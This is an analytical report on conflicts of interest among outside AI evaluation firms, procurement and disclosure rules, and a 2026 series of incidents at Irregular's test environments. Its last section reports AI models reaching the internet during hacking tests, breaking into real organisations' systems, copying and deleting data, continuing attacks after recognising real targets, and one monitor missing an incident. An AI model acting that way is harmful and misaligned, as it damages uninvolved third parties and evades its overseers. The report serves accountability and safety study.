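The AI Office should therefore have the contractor build spare tasks of similar difficulty. Separately, the European Commission is consulting experts on standards for evaluators that developers hire.

### How the American centre obtains tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is AISI's American counterpart. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. Unlike the European Commission, it has relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. In August 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement described the agreements' purpose but not their detailed terms, such as whether a developer could restrict the tests or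 delay publication.

The centre's own staff test models. In late 2024, they and AISI's staff published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI does not need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Federal law generally makes it a crime for government employees to work on a matter in which they know they have a financial interest, so a tester who owns a lot of shares in a developer would normally have to sell them or stay out of that developer's evaluation.

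CAISI has also paid for outside work. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that studies biological threats, describes its part in the EU's CBRN lot as its second major government contract for such evaluations, after an award from CAISI. This single example from biology is weak evidence of the terms CAISI would negotiate with a security firm.

American rules on contractors' conflicts of interest apply when the government buys something. A developer that gives CAISI access to a model under a voluntary agreement is not selling the government a service, so those rules do not apply to it. Any limits on the developer's influence over the test would have to come from the agreement.

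### Three kinds of organisational conflict

In American procurement, an organisational conflict of interest arises when a company's other activities could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage over other bidders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from losing bidders, described three kinds in a 1995 decision, *Aetna Government Health Plans*.

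"Biased ground rules" means that a company has helped write the rules of a competition it may enter. If CAISI paid a security firm to write the specification for a cyber range, the firm might describe a network much like the one it already sells, perhaps innocently, because it knows that kind best. The usual remedy is to bar the firm from bidding for the range. Such a bar can also prevent useful work, since it would have stopped Pattern Labs from building the evaluations it planned for AISI.

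"Impaired objectivity" means that a contractor would have to judge its own work or the work of a company in which it has a financial interest. A security firm would be in this position if CAISI hired it to test an OpenAI model while OpenAI was also one of the firm's major clients.

"Unequal access to information" means a company has learned something confidential through one government contract that could help it win another. If CAISI hired a firm to host evaluations from several suppliers, the firm could study its rivals' methods and then bid against them. This category is meant to protect other bidders, so it is poorly suited to preventing a contractor from leaking private tasks to an AI developer. Such a leak could damage the evaluation more, but the government would have to rely mainly on the contract's confidentiality terms to prevent it.

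### The rewritten rules, mitigation and waivers

The rules on these conflicts are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most US government purchases. Its long-standing text required the contracting officer, the official with authority to sign the contract, to look for potential conflicts as early as possible and to avoid, neutralise or mitigate any significant ones before awarding the contract.

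In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation to remove most provisions not required by statute. Agencies began using replacement text before the formal rule-making, so bidders need to check which version applies to their tender.

The rewrite can shorten or move the conflict rules, but abolishing them would take an act of Congress, because the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act of 2022 requires the regulation to define all three kinds of conflict. The Act also calls for guidance on contractors' relationships with private companies, and for clauses that agencies can use to make contractors disclose relevant information and to limit the later work they may bid for. Agencies use these clauses as needed, so CAISI would have to choose to ask for something as specific as a list of a contractor's AI developer clients.

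A bidder with a potential conflict can propose a mitigation plan. One common measure is a firewall, which separates the staff and files for one contract from those for another. This works reasonably well against unequal access to information, because staff can't use information they haven't seen. It does much less for impaired objectivity. If the firm could lose its largest client over a bad test result, it has the same reason to be lenient whichever team runs the test. GAO has generally taken the same view.

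A better plan would give the conflicted part of the work to someone else. For example, the security firm could build CAISI's tasks, and CAISI's staff or an unconnected subcontractor could run them on the client's model. AISI already divides its work on cyber ranges this way.

If no plan is good enough, the agency can choose another bidder or waive the rule. Under the long-standing text, a waiver needs a written request that describes the conflict, and a senior official must decide that applying the rule would not be in the government's interest. CAISI might have a good case for a waiver if only one firm could test for an urgent threat. But a waiver leaves the conflict in place, so CAISI would need to check the results more carefully than usual.

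A losing bidder can challenge the contracting officer's decision before GAO, but must present hard facts, not just suspicion. Rivals in a small industry are likely to know who works for whom, so their challenges could reveal conflicts that officials missed. Challenges are less useful when CAISI awards a contract without competition or when every bidder has the same developers as clients.

### What Americans can find out

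Federal agencies must report most contracts to public databases, which list the supplier, value and dates. An agency that awards a large contract without full competition must generally also publish its reasons. These records can show that CAISI hired a security firm, but not necessarily how CAISI handled any conflicts of interest involving the firm's other clients.

Anyone can request the mitigation plan under the US Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from others. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that a company does not have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information can count as confidential if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government on the understanding that officials would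 do the same. To withhold it, an agency must still reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects.

A security firm's client list could easily qualify for Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act, which, unlike its British equivalent, has no public-interest test that could override it. Another federal law protects a bidder's proposal from release unless the contract includes it. If CAISI wanted the public to see how it handled a conflict of interest, requiring a publishable summary in the contract would be safer than relying on later information requests.

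The conflict-of-interest rules in the European column below come from the chatbot tender, because the same department issued both that tender and the AI safety one.

| | European Commission | US government |
|---|---|---|
| What must bidders declare? | Relationships with listed companies, including work for them by team members in the past three years | Information relevant to a possible conflict, if the agency's clauses require it |
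| Who judges it? | The Commission, while evaluating bids | The contracting officer; losing bidders can complain to GAO |
| What can the buyer require? | Measures to reduce the conflict, with rejection if they are inadequate | A mitigation plan, a firewall, a different contractor for part of the work, or exclusion; a senior official can waive the rule |
| What does the public see? | The tender notice and winners' announcements, but not normally the declarations | The supplier, value and dates, and often the reasons for awarding a contract without competition, but rarely the mitigation plan |

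## 2024 to mid-2026: firms that serve developers and governments at once

Irregular, Gray Swan and Faculty supply the British government and also do business with AI developers. Irregular and Gray Swan test developers' models before release, and Faculty has resold OpenAI's models. Each firm also sells other products or advice, and some of Irregular's investors own shares in the developers it tests.

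### Irregular's clients and products

Dan Lahav, formerly in AI research at IBM, and Omer Nevo, formerly in research at Google, founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, the firm also calls itself a partner of the British government in "vetting cyber capabilities".

Irregular advises clients on security plans, compliance and deployment policy, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). Nevo says in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that it also helps train clients' models to be safer. If Irregular helps train a model and then tests its safety, it is reviewing its own work. It could give the two jobs to different people, but Nevo says it has 50 staff. An equal split among four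 developers and its government clients, counted as one group, would give each ten people, so keeping every client's work separate would be difficult.

The firm also influences tests that it doesn't run. According to Irregular (2025), the British government and Anthropic both use SOLVE, its framework for scoring the difficulty of hacking tasks, and Anthropic used it to assess Claude 4. A shared scale makes results easier to compare, but it also makes the tests less independent. If SOLVE overstated the difficulty of certain tasks, AISI and Anthropic could both overestimate the hacking ability of a model that solved them, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

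### Investors with shares in both

Irregular's $80 million in funding came in two rounds. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, invested $30 million, then joined Redpoint Ventures and others in a round of about $50 million a few weeks later, according to CTech, an Israeli business news site. Irregular was worth $450 million at the time, according to CNBC figures repeated in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

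Sequoia also owns shares in at least three developers:

- It first backed OpenAI in 2021 and has invested in several rounds since, according to Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026).
- It has invested in xAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI backer Sequoia Capital in talks to join Anthropic’s proposed $25B megaround* (2026).
- It was one of four lead investors when Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

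A 0.05% fall in Anthropic's value would be about $480 million, more than Irregular was worth in 2025. Sequoia presumably owns a much larger percentage of Irregular than of Anthropic, but it could still lose more from a damaging report about Anthropic than from harm to Irregular's reputation.

There is no sign that Sequoia has tried to influence a test, and because it holds stakes in competing developers, it has no simple reason to favour one of them. But it has an interest in customers trusting advanced models generally, and in avoiding a disaster that would destroy that trust.

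Irregular's access to developers was part of its appeal to Sequoia Capital, which invested in the firm. Sequoia's *Partnering with Irregular* praises this "unprecedented access" and predicts that the firm's current work will later protect ordinary businesses. If a developer cut off Irregular, the firm would therefore lose both a fee and knowledge it hopes to sell to other customers.

These ties may soon grow. In September 2026, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks were leading a new investment in Irregular, though the deal was not final. Greenoaks was another lead investor in Anthropic's May round, and Thrive led OpenAI's October 2024 round. If the deal goes through, at least three of Irregular's four lead investors will also have major investments in its clients. Turning away every fund with shares in a developer would leave a testing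 firm with far fewer places to raise money, but the firm could easily disclose its investors' shares in developers alongside its results.

### Gray Swan and OpenAI's board

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Gray Swan in 2023. That year they had found that adding a string of apparently random characters to a prompt could defeat several companies' safeguards. OpenAI became the firm's first client less than a month after it launched, according to the Bosnian edition of a Forbes profile, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan tested whether OpenAI's o1 models would produce violent content and malicious code. It now also works for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance.

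In May 2026, Gray Swan announced $40 million in new funding (Gray Swan, 2026). Forbes put the firm's value at $200 million and reported that leading AI developers still supplied most of its revenue. In Gray Swan's Arena, more than 15,000 people compete to attack AI models. The firm uses their attacks to train two other products: Shade, which attacks models automatically, and Cygnal, which blocks harmful behaviour while a model is in use.

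This arrangement helps customers, because an attack discovered on one model can improve the protection of another. It also gives Gray Swan a reason to say that models are unsafe unless they have additional protection. The firm's dependence on developers gives it a reason to be lenient, but the two biases would not necessarily cancel out, because the firm could exaggerate the weaknesses that Cygnal can fix and play down the others.

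Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, is also on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and chairs its safety and security committee, which oversees major model releases. The committee may therefore have to judge a model partly on Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI used Gray Swan's results in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example.

OpenAI has a good reason to want Kolter on the committee, since few people know more about breaking AI safeguards. He could still leave the room when the committee discusses Gray Swan's results and stay out of decisions about hiring the firm. OpenAI may already require this, although Forbes describes both of his roles without mentioning such a rule.

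Snowflake, a data company, is a customer of Gray Swan and also invested in its May round through its venture arm. Snowflake uses Gray Swan's software to test its AI agents and has built Cygnal into its platform. If Gray Swan published a favourable test of those agents, readers would need to know about these ties.

### Faculty and the sale of testing firms

Faculty is mainly an AI consultancy. In January 2025, the Guardian reported that Faculty resold other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advised organisations on how to use them. At the time, Faculty was also studying the safeguards of commercial AI systems for DSIT. If those systems included OpenAI's models, Faculty was looking for weaknesses in products it sold.

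In January 2026, the consultancy Accenture announced that it would buy Faculty. A month earlier, it had announced partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to bring their models to its business clients. The purchase gives Faculty a parent company that earns money from helping those developers succeed. The government's standard terms let it end a contract if a supplier changes hands without its approval, but the Faculty evaluation contracts that DSIT has published had already finished.

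Other testing firms have been sold. Deloitte bought the business of Gryphon Scientific, AISI's biosecurity contractor, in 2024. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence that year, and Check Point bought Lakera in 2025. These sales may give the testers new conflicts of interest, but none of the buyers is a leading model developer. By contrast, OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, including those built on competitors' models. Promptfoo's main tool is open source, so users who distrust it can at least inspect the code.

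### Work for both sides at the same time

| Firm | Work for the British government | Connection with a developer during the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Private hacking tasks and tests of agents' safeguards, June–October 2024 | Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 |
| Irregular, then Pattern Labs | Evaluation plan, evaluations and safeguards research, September 2024–June 2025 | OpenAI published the firm's tests of o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 |
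| Faculty | Map of commercial AI safeguards, November 2024–March 2025 | Faculty resold OpenAI's models |

Irregular's position may have helped AISI, because a firm that had just tested o3 would know which hacking tasks were already too easy for the model. But the firm's staff could also have helped OpenAI, perhaps unintentionally, to prepare for the sort of tasks the government was planning.

Gray Swan's case is more awkward because AISI wanted its hacking tasks to stay private. Halfway through the four-month contract, Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined a developer's board. Nothing suggests that he passed anything on, and his appointment was public, so DSIT could have taken precautions. A term barring him from seeing the tasks would have been enough. DSIT's published contracts don't show whether it asked for one.

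AISI has its own links with developers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic also supports the project, and Kolter is on its advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

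The project funds outside research, not AISI's tests. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express, puts government funding for the institute at £360 million. OpenAI's contribution is less than 2% of that amount, a much weaker tie than a testing firm's dependence on developers for most of its revenue.

### What system cards reveal about the testers

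Gray Swan advertises that developers have cited it in 11 recent system cards, but a cited firm's involvement can vary. Irregular ran hacking tests on Astra for OpenAI, whereas for Claude 4, Anthropic used Irregular's SOLVE framework. Readers who see only a firm's name may assume that it examined the whole model and approved the conclusions.

OpenAI wrote the system cards for GPT-5 and Astra, and Irregular published its own accounts. Having both is useful because only Irregular's account of Astra mentioned the disabled browser sandbox. But OpenAI's contracts give it a right of approval, so a firm's own report may not be fully independent.

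METR, a non-profit, gave a fuller account of its arrangements when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. It said that it had received access about four weeks before release and worked under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. Disclosing these terms let readers take OpenAI's control into account, but did not remove it.

A developer could publish the same details about every security firm in a system card, along with whether it paid the firm and what else it buys from the firm. It wouldn't need to reveal the exact fee. The firm could state whether less than 10%, 10% to 25%, or more than 25% of its revenue came from the developer, which would be a better measure of dependence than the price of one test.

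Confidentiality agreements can also keep a security firm from warning other clients. If Irregular found a weakness in OpenAI's model that probably exists in Anthropic's too, a strict agreement could prevent it from telling Anthropic, even though an attacker might soon discover the same weakness. Software companies often handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately alerts every affected company before publishing. Developers could write an exception for such warnings into their contracts with testers.

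### DeAngelo's argument about future fees

In 1981, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo published two papers that explain why an auditor's other clients can matter as much as the one it is auditing. She defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor will both find a problem and report it. Finding it depends mostly on competence, and reporting it depends on independence.

An auditor has to learn how a new client works, so the first audit is expensive. Later audits cost less, and a client that switched auditors would have to pay for that learning again. The existing auditor can therefore charge more than its own costs without losing the job. A client that dislikes a report can threaten to take away these future profits.

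Auditors sometimes offer the first audit at a loss to win the later ones. Regulators worried that this made auditors less independent. DeAngelo replied that the initial loss is a sunk cost and can't affect what the auditor does next, and that the threat to independence comes from the profits the auditor still expects to earn.

The same reasoning applies to security firms, which have to learn a developer's systems and connect their own tools to them.

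DeAngelo's second point is more favourable to large firms. If an auditor is caught concealing a problem, it may lose its other clients and the profits they bring. An auditor with more clients has more to lose, so it should be more willing to report bad news.

### A worked example

Suppose each developer is worth £2 million in future profit to a security firm, and reporting a serious weakness carries a 30% risk of losing the client. The expected cost to the firm of reporting the weakness is £600,000.

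If the firm conceals the weakness, there is a 10% chance that someone will expose it, so the expected cost of concealment is 10% of what the firm would lose from exposure. A firm that cared only about money would conceal the weakness if exposure would cost less than £6 million, because 10% of £6 million is also £600,000.

Now suppose that exposure drives away every client except the developer the firm protected. A firm with four clients would lose three, worth £6 million, so honesty and concealment would leave it equally well off. Honesty would pay only if the firm had at least five clients, or at least four if the protected developer left too.

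The table changes one assumption at a time. In every row the protected developer stays.

| Assumption | Exposure must cost more than | Clients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | £6 million | 5 |
| Each other client has only a 50% chance of leaving | £6 million | 8 |
| The chance of exposure is 2% | £30 million | 17 |
| The chance of exposure is 30% | £2 million | 3 |
| Honesty carries a 10% risk of losing the client | £2 million | 3 |
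| The protected client is worth £6 million and the others £2 million each | £18 million | 11 |

These figures are invented, so they can't be used to judge whether Irregular, with four developers named as clients, or Gray Swan, with six, has enough clients to be independent. They suggest that counting clients is a poor test of independence if one developer is much more valuable than the others. The chance of exposure also matters a great deal. A tester that fabricated a result might be reasonably likely to be caught, but one that stopped a little early or chose slightly easier tasks would have only a tiny chance of being caught.

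### Why a small market weakens the protection

No security firm could find 17 frontier developers to work for. Selling to other businesses would give it more to lose, and Gray Swan already has over 20 customers in total. But the firm's work for developers may impress those businesses. An investor in Gray Swan made this argument, saying that corporate security teams were starting to expect the same standard as the developers. If losing OpenAI would also put off some of those customers, OpenAI is worth more to the firm than the profit on OpenAI's contracts, and the firm would lose more money by being honest.

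It's also doubtful that developers would drop a security firm for being lenient. In DeAngelo's account, auditors lose clients after a scandal because companies want an auditor that investors trust. A developer might want the same from a security firm, especially if regulators or customers relied on the firm's reports. But a developer that mainly wanted a flattering system card would have little reason to leave a firm that had been lenient with a competitor.

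Irregular's experience in 2026 provides some evidence of how developers treat a supplier after a public failure. After models from several clients reached the internet from its test environments, Nevo told Globes that the firm had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger. He had an interest in saying so, but Globes reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also said they were continuing to work with the firm. The clients may have had good reasons to stay, since the failure did not involve lenient evaluation and Irregular accepted only part of the responsibility.

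Still, developers seem reluctant to drop a supplier they would struggle to replace. This could make both honesty and leniency safer for the supplier. If OpenAI can't easily replace Irregular, Irregular risks less by giving it bad news. In the worked example, cutting the risk from honesty to 10% reduces the number of clients needed from five to three. If each of the other clients also had only a 50% chance of leaving after exposure, the firm would need four.

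A bigger difference is that a company auditor's opinion goes to shareholders, while a security firm testing AI usually reports to the developer. The firm can tell the developer the whole truth and let it decide what to publish, so the firm may never have to choose between honesty and its next contract. The public could still get a misleading picture, and the firm's reputation for good private work would not suffer.

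### The firms' case

Developers have strong reasons to want accurate private results, because a weakness that a tester misses could let someone attack their customers a month later. A security firm that kept missing such weaknesses would soon lose business, even if its clients liked working with it.

Working for many developers also makes the firms better at testing. Gray Swan says Arena has produced more than a million records of attacks, and its testers can try a method that worked on one company's model against another's. A firm that refused all work for developers would have to learn from public models, after the developers had fixed many of the weaknesses. It would also have more trouble hiring skilled attackers, who want to work on the newest systems.

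The need for early access makes the case stronger. Test results can affect the decision to release a model only if the testing happens before release. Developers will give an unreleased model only to people they trust, and a firm earns that trust partly through earlier jobs.

Government buyers can also check a security firm's work. AISI's roughly 100 employees have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Indian Express. They got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. If a security firm had called those safeguards impenetrable, AISI could have disproved the claim.

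This is a convincing case for letting firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan test models, but a much weaker one for keeping their other relationships secret or letting developers decide what the firms can publish. The argument from reputation in particular works only if outsiders can find out when a firm has done a bad job.

AISI's checks are also hard to copy. Its American counterpart, CAISI, will receive only about $10 million this year. AISI itself still depends on developers for early access, so it can't independently repeat every test that a security firm runs for those developers.

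### Non-profit evaluators

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It also has no venture investors and no defensive products to sell. This removes most of the financial conflicts that Irregular and Gray Swan have. But METR still depends on developers for access. Without that access, an organisation known for testing the latest models would find it harder to attract staff and donations, so in DeAngelo's terms METR has something valuable to lose even though it earns no fee.

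In 2026, OpenAI enlisted two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess part of an incident in which its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI published their report alongside its own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the two reports showed that OpenAI took a week to realise its agents were responsible. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access can therefore contribute to an account that embarrasses it. However, OpenAI chose the reviewers, and they assessed only part of the incident.

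Non-profits can also fail to be open about their funding. OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying, or that it had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more transparent.

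OpenAI had announced a score of over 25% for o3. When Epoch tested the public version in April 2025, it got about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and OpenAI and Epoch used different selections of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access or that its funding influenced Epoch.

### Has a conflict of interest changed a result?

There is no documented case of a conflict of interest changing the result of an AI evaluation by Irregular, Gray Swan or Faculty. The closest comparison is the FrontierMath episode, which showed undisclosed funding but not a biased score.

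The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders have had few chances to find one. Developers control much of the evidence, including unpublished reports, earlier drafts and test records. As in Gujarat, finding out whether a case exists would take a second team. Someone without ties to the developer would have to rerun a firm's tests on the same version of the model, or compare the firm's original report with the one the developer allowed it to publish.

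## April to September 2026: the failed test environments at Irregular

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during hacking tests in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that they had no internet access, but the environments had an open connection. There is no evidence that Irregular's ties to its clients caused the fault. Those ties matter more to the firm's later decision about how much to tell the public, because the incidents embarrassed the companies paying it.

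### How the fault came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six were attempts at the same task and hit the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. All three happened in Irregular's environments.

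Anthropic had identified the incidents by Friday 24 July but did not tell Irregular or the affected organisations until Monday 27 July. It had stopped its own hacking tests on Thursday 23 July, but other developers may have kept using the same environments over the weekend. Nothing indicates that the delay led to another attack, though an immediate warning would have let Irregular close the connection sooner.

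Irregular passed the warning on quickly. It told OpenAI on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it told all the developers concerned in late July. Probably Anthropic found the fault and Irregular then found the other clients' cases, although Irregular wrote in its 14 August postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that it had identified the problem "as part of our review", which could suggest that it found the fault itself.

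The developers disclosed the incidents one at a time over seven weeks. The table's entries for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies' own statements. The entries for Meta and Google come from press reports, including *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

| Developer and model | Date of test | Effect on real systems | Developer learned | Public learned |
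|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Broke into outside organisations' systems | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | Copied one company's user data and deleted records | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | 24 July | 30 July |
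| Anthropic, internal research model | April or later | Broke into one company's application | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, model not named | Not given | Broke into one website | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta, model not named | Not given | Breached one company | Late July | Early August |
| Google, Gemini | May | Entered three companies' systems | Late July | 18 September |

Adding up the table would overstate the number of victims, because Irregular says that models from several clients attacked the same website.

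Anthropic reported more serious damage in September than it had in July. In July, it wrote that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a longer assessment in September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

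Anthropic's July review missed the January incident because the AI agent used to find the relevant records overlooked some of them. Staff came across these records in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit evaluator that had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models wrote and did. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

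That result is reassuring, but it depends on an AI reviewer. Anthropic also found that one of its newer automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

### Who set up the network

Irregular built and ran the environments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic trace the open connection to a misconfiguration there. In July, Anthropic also blamed a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. Constantin attributes that word to OpenAI, but OpenAI did not use it in its own statement. A misconfiguration is the fault of whoever chose the wrong setting, but if there was a misunderstanding, Anthropic and Irregular may never have properly agreed whether the test should have internet access, and Anthropic would share the blame.

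Irregular's postmortem fits either explanation. The firm wrote that it had unintentionally made internet access available, but also that it would agree each test's set-up with clients more clearly in future. In November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference that the isolation controls had not been set up as intended, and blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. His account makes a wrong setting at Irregular the better explanation, although he gave few technical details.

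He also said the firm had solved the problem on "the same day where everything happened". Models had been reaching the internet from its environments since at least January, so he presumably meant the day Irregular found out.

Anthropic made a separate mistake in its instructions to the models. It told them they had no internet access, but not which systems they were allowed to attack. Irregular says the instructions in its best-documented case included the address of the intended target, but giving a model an address doesn't bar it from looking for other targets.

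### Who should have checked it

Either company could have caught the fault before the tests began. Anthropic conceded that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal it sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admitted that its company-wide security effort that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

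Sampling is a poor way to find runs this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so if Anthropic had examined a random 1% of the runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Live monitoring would have had far more opportunity to catch such runs, because each of the seven now known lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Irregular argued that these tests are hard to monitor because the logs are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security software flags almost everything. This is a fair point about judging what a model does inside the environment, but a less convincing explanation for missing an open connection. A sealed environment should have no outside traffic except to the model itself, so an alert for any other connection would have been enough.

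The firm's deadlines left little time for checking. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results from thousands of simulations. A 34-hour run would take up almost half of even a 72-hour window. The firm's dependence on its clients could have contributed to the failure, since a company with a few large customers may hesitate to tell one of them that a test isn't ready. But Irregular hasn't said who set the deadlines or whether it ever asked for more time.

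### What the models did once connected

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the extent to which a model behaves as its developer intends. The models had generally described what they found on the internet as part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value.

Anthropic changed its mind in September after restarting the models from points in the original transcripts and altering the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped its original attack after concluding that the target was real, which Anthropic had presented in July as encouraging. But the model continued attacking in most of the repeats, so the original outcome may have been luck.

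Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the target as a real company in its written reasoning but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic now describes the models' behaviour as reckless and their reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

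Irregular judged the models less harshly, writing that the incident it examined revealed nothing particularly notable about any of them because the website lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. This explanation puts more of the blame on Irregular's own set-up, so the firm was hardly protecting itself, but it was convenient for the clients whose models had attacked the site. Anthropic's later assessment deserves more weight because Anthropic had access to the transcripts and its conclusion made its own product look worse.

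The models' behaviour doesn't excuse the open connection. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

### One issue or several

Irregular described the developers' disclosures as "the same underlying issue" and attributed it to a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic, however, reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Both companies can be right about the network, since every incident required an open connection, but the incidents' other causes varied.

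Irregular invented a company for a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data, without realising that the company's name matched a real website's. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model each attacked a real target that happened to share a fictional company's name. Google's model also targeted a real company with a similar name, according to *הישראלי שבלב פריצות מודלי ה־AI*, a Hebrew interview in Globes with Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo. A name match does not explain what Mythos 5 or Anthropic's internal research model did.

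Some of the tasks also seem to have been broken. Opus 4.7 and the internal research model had trouble reaching their intended targets before they turned to the internet. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Closing the internet connection would have protected the public from these faults, but it would not have fixed the tasks.

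If a broken task prevents a model from reaching its target, the model will fail however capable it is, and a developer could mistake the low score for a sign of safety. Outside reviewers of the incidents should therefore examine whether the tests measured what they were meant to, as well as why the test environments had internet access.

### What Irregular told the public

On 7 August, a week after Anthropic's announcement, Martin reported that Irregular had declined to say whether the fault had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and there were "no current open issues". Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then.

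The postmortem a week later was more misleading. In its summary, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", which would lead most readers to think that every affected client had come forward, but Google did not confirm its case until 18 September. Further down, the firm referred more carefully to "some of the relevant parties", though even an attentive reader would have struggled to learn from this that another developer was involved.

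Security experts criticised the postmortem in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, which noted that the firm used words such as "several" and "a handful" instead of giving the number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained of "a lot of marketing spin" and pointed out that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because Irregular gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and set no standard for judging them.

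Woodward also thought Irregular's explanation of the matching name was confused. The firm blamed a staff oversight, said the real website was obscure, and warned that new websites can appear after a test is designed. Its plan to keep rechecking names would help most with new websites, but Irregular didn't say whether this one was new.

Justin Elze, chief technology officer at the security consultancy TrustedSec, thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling tests. That standard is reasonable for keeping an environment sealed, but perhaps harsh for judging a model's actions over hundreds of steps.

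The critics' case is weak on one point, whether Irregular notified the affected third parties. Irregular stated in its postmortem that it had ensured they were notified, although The Record reported that the firm did not say whether it had notified them. Irregular did not specify in the postmortem who contacted them or when.

Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about the postmortem. In the document, it defended the timing as respecting its clients' own disclosure processes, and it promised a white paper on safer testing. Letting affected organisations secure their systems before publishing details is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Irregular gave no total. With so few leading developers, though, even a total might have led people to guess that Google was the missing one.

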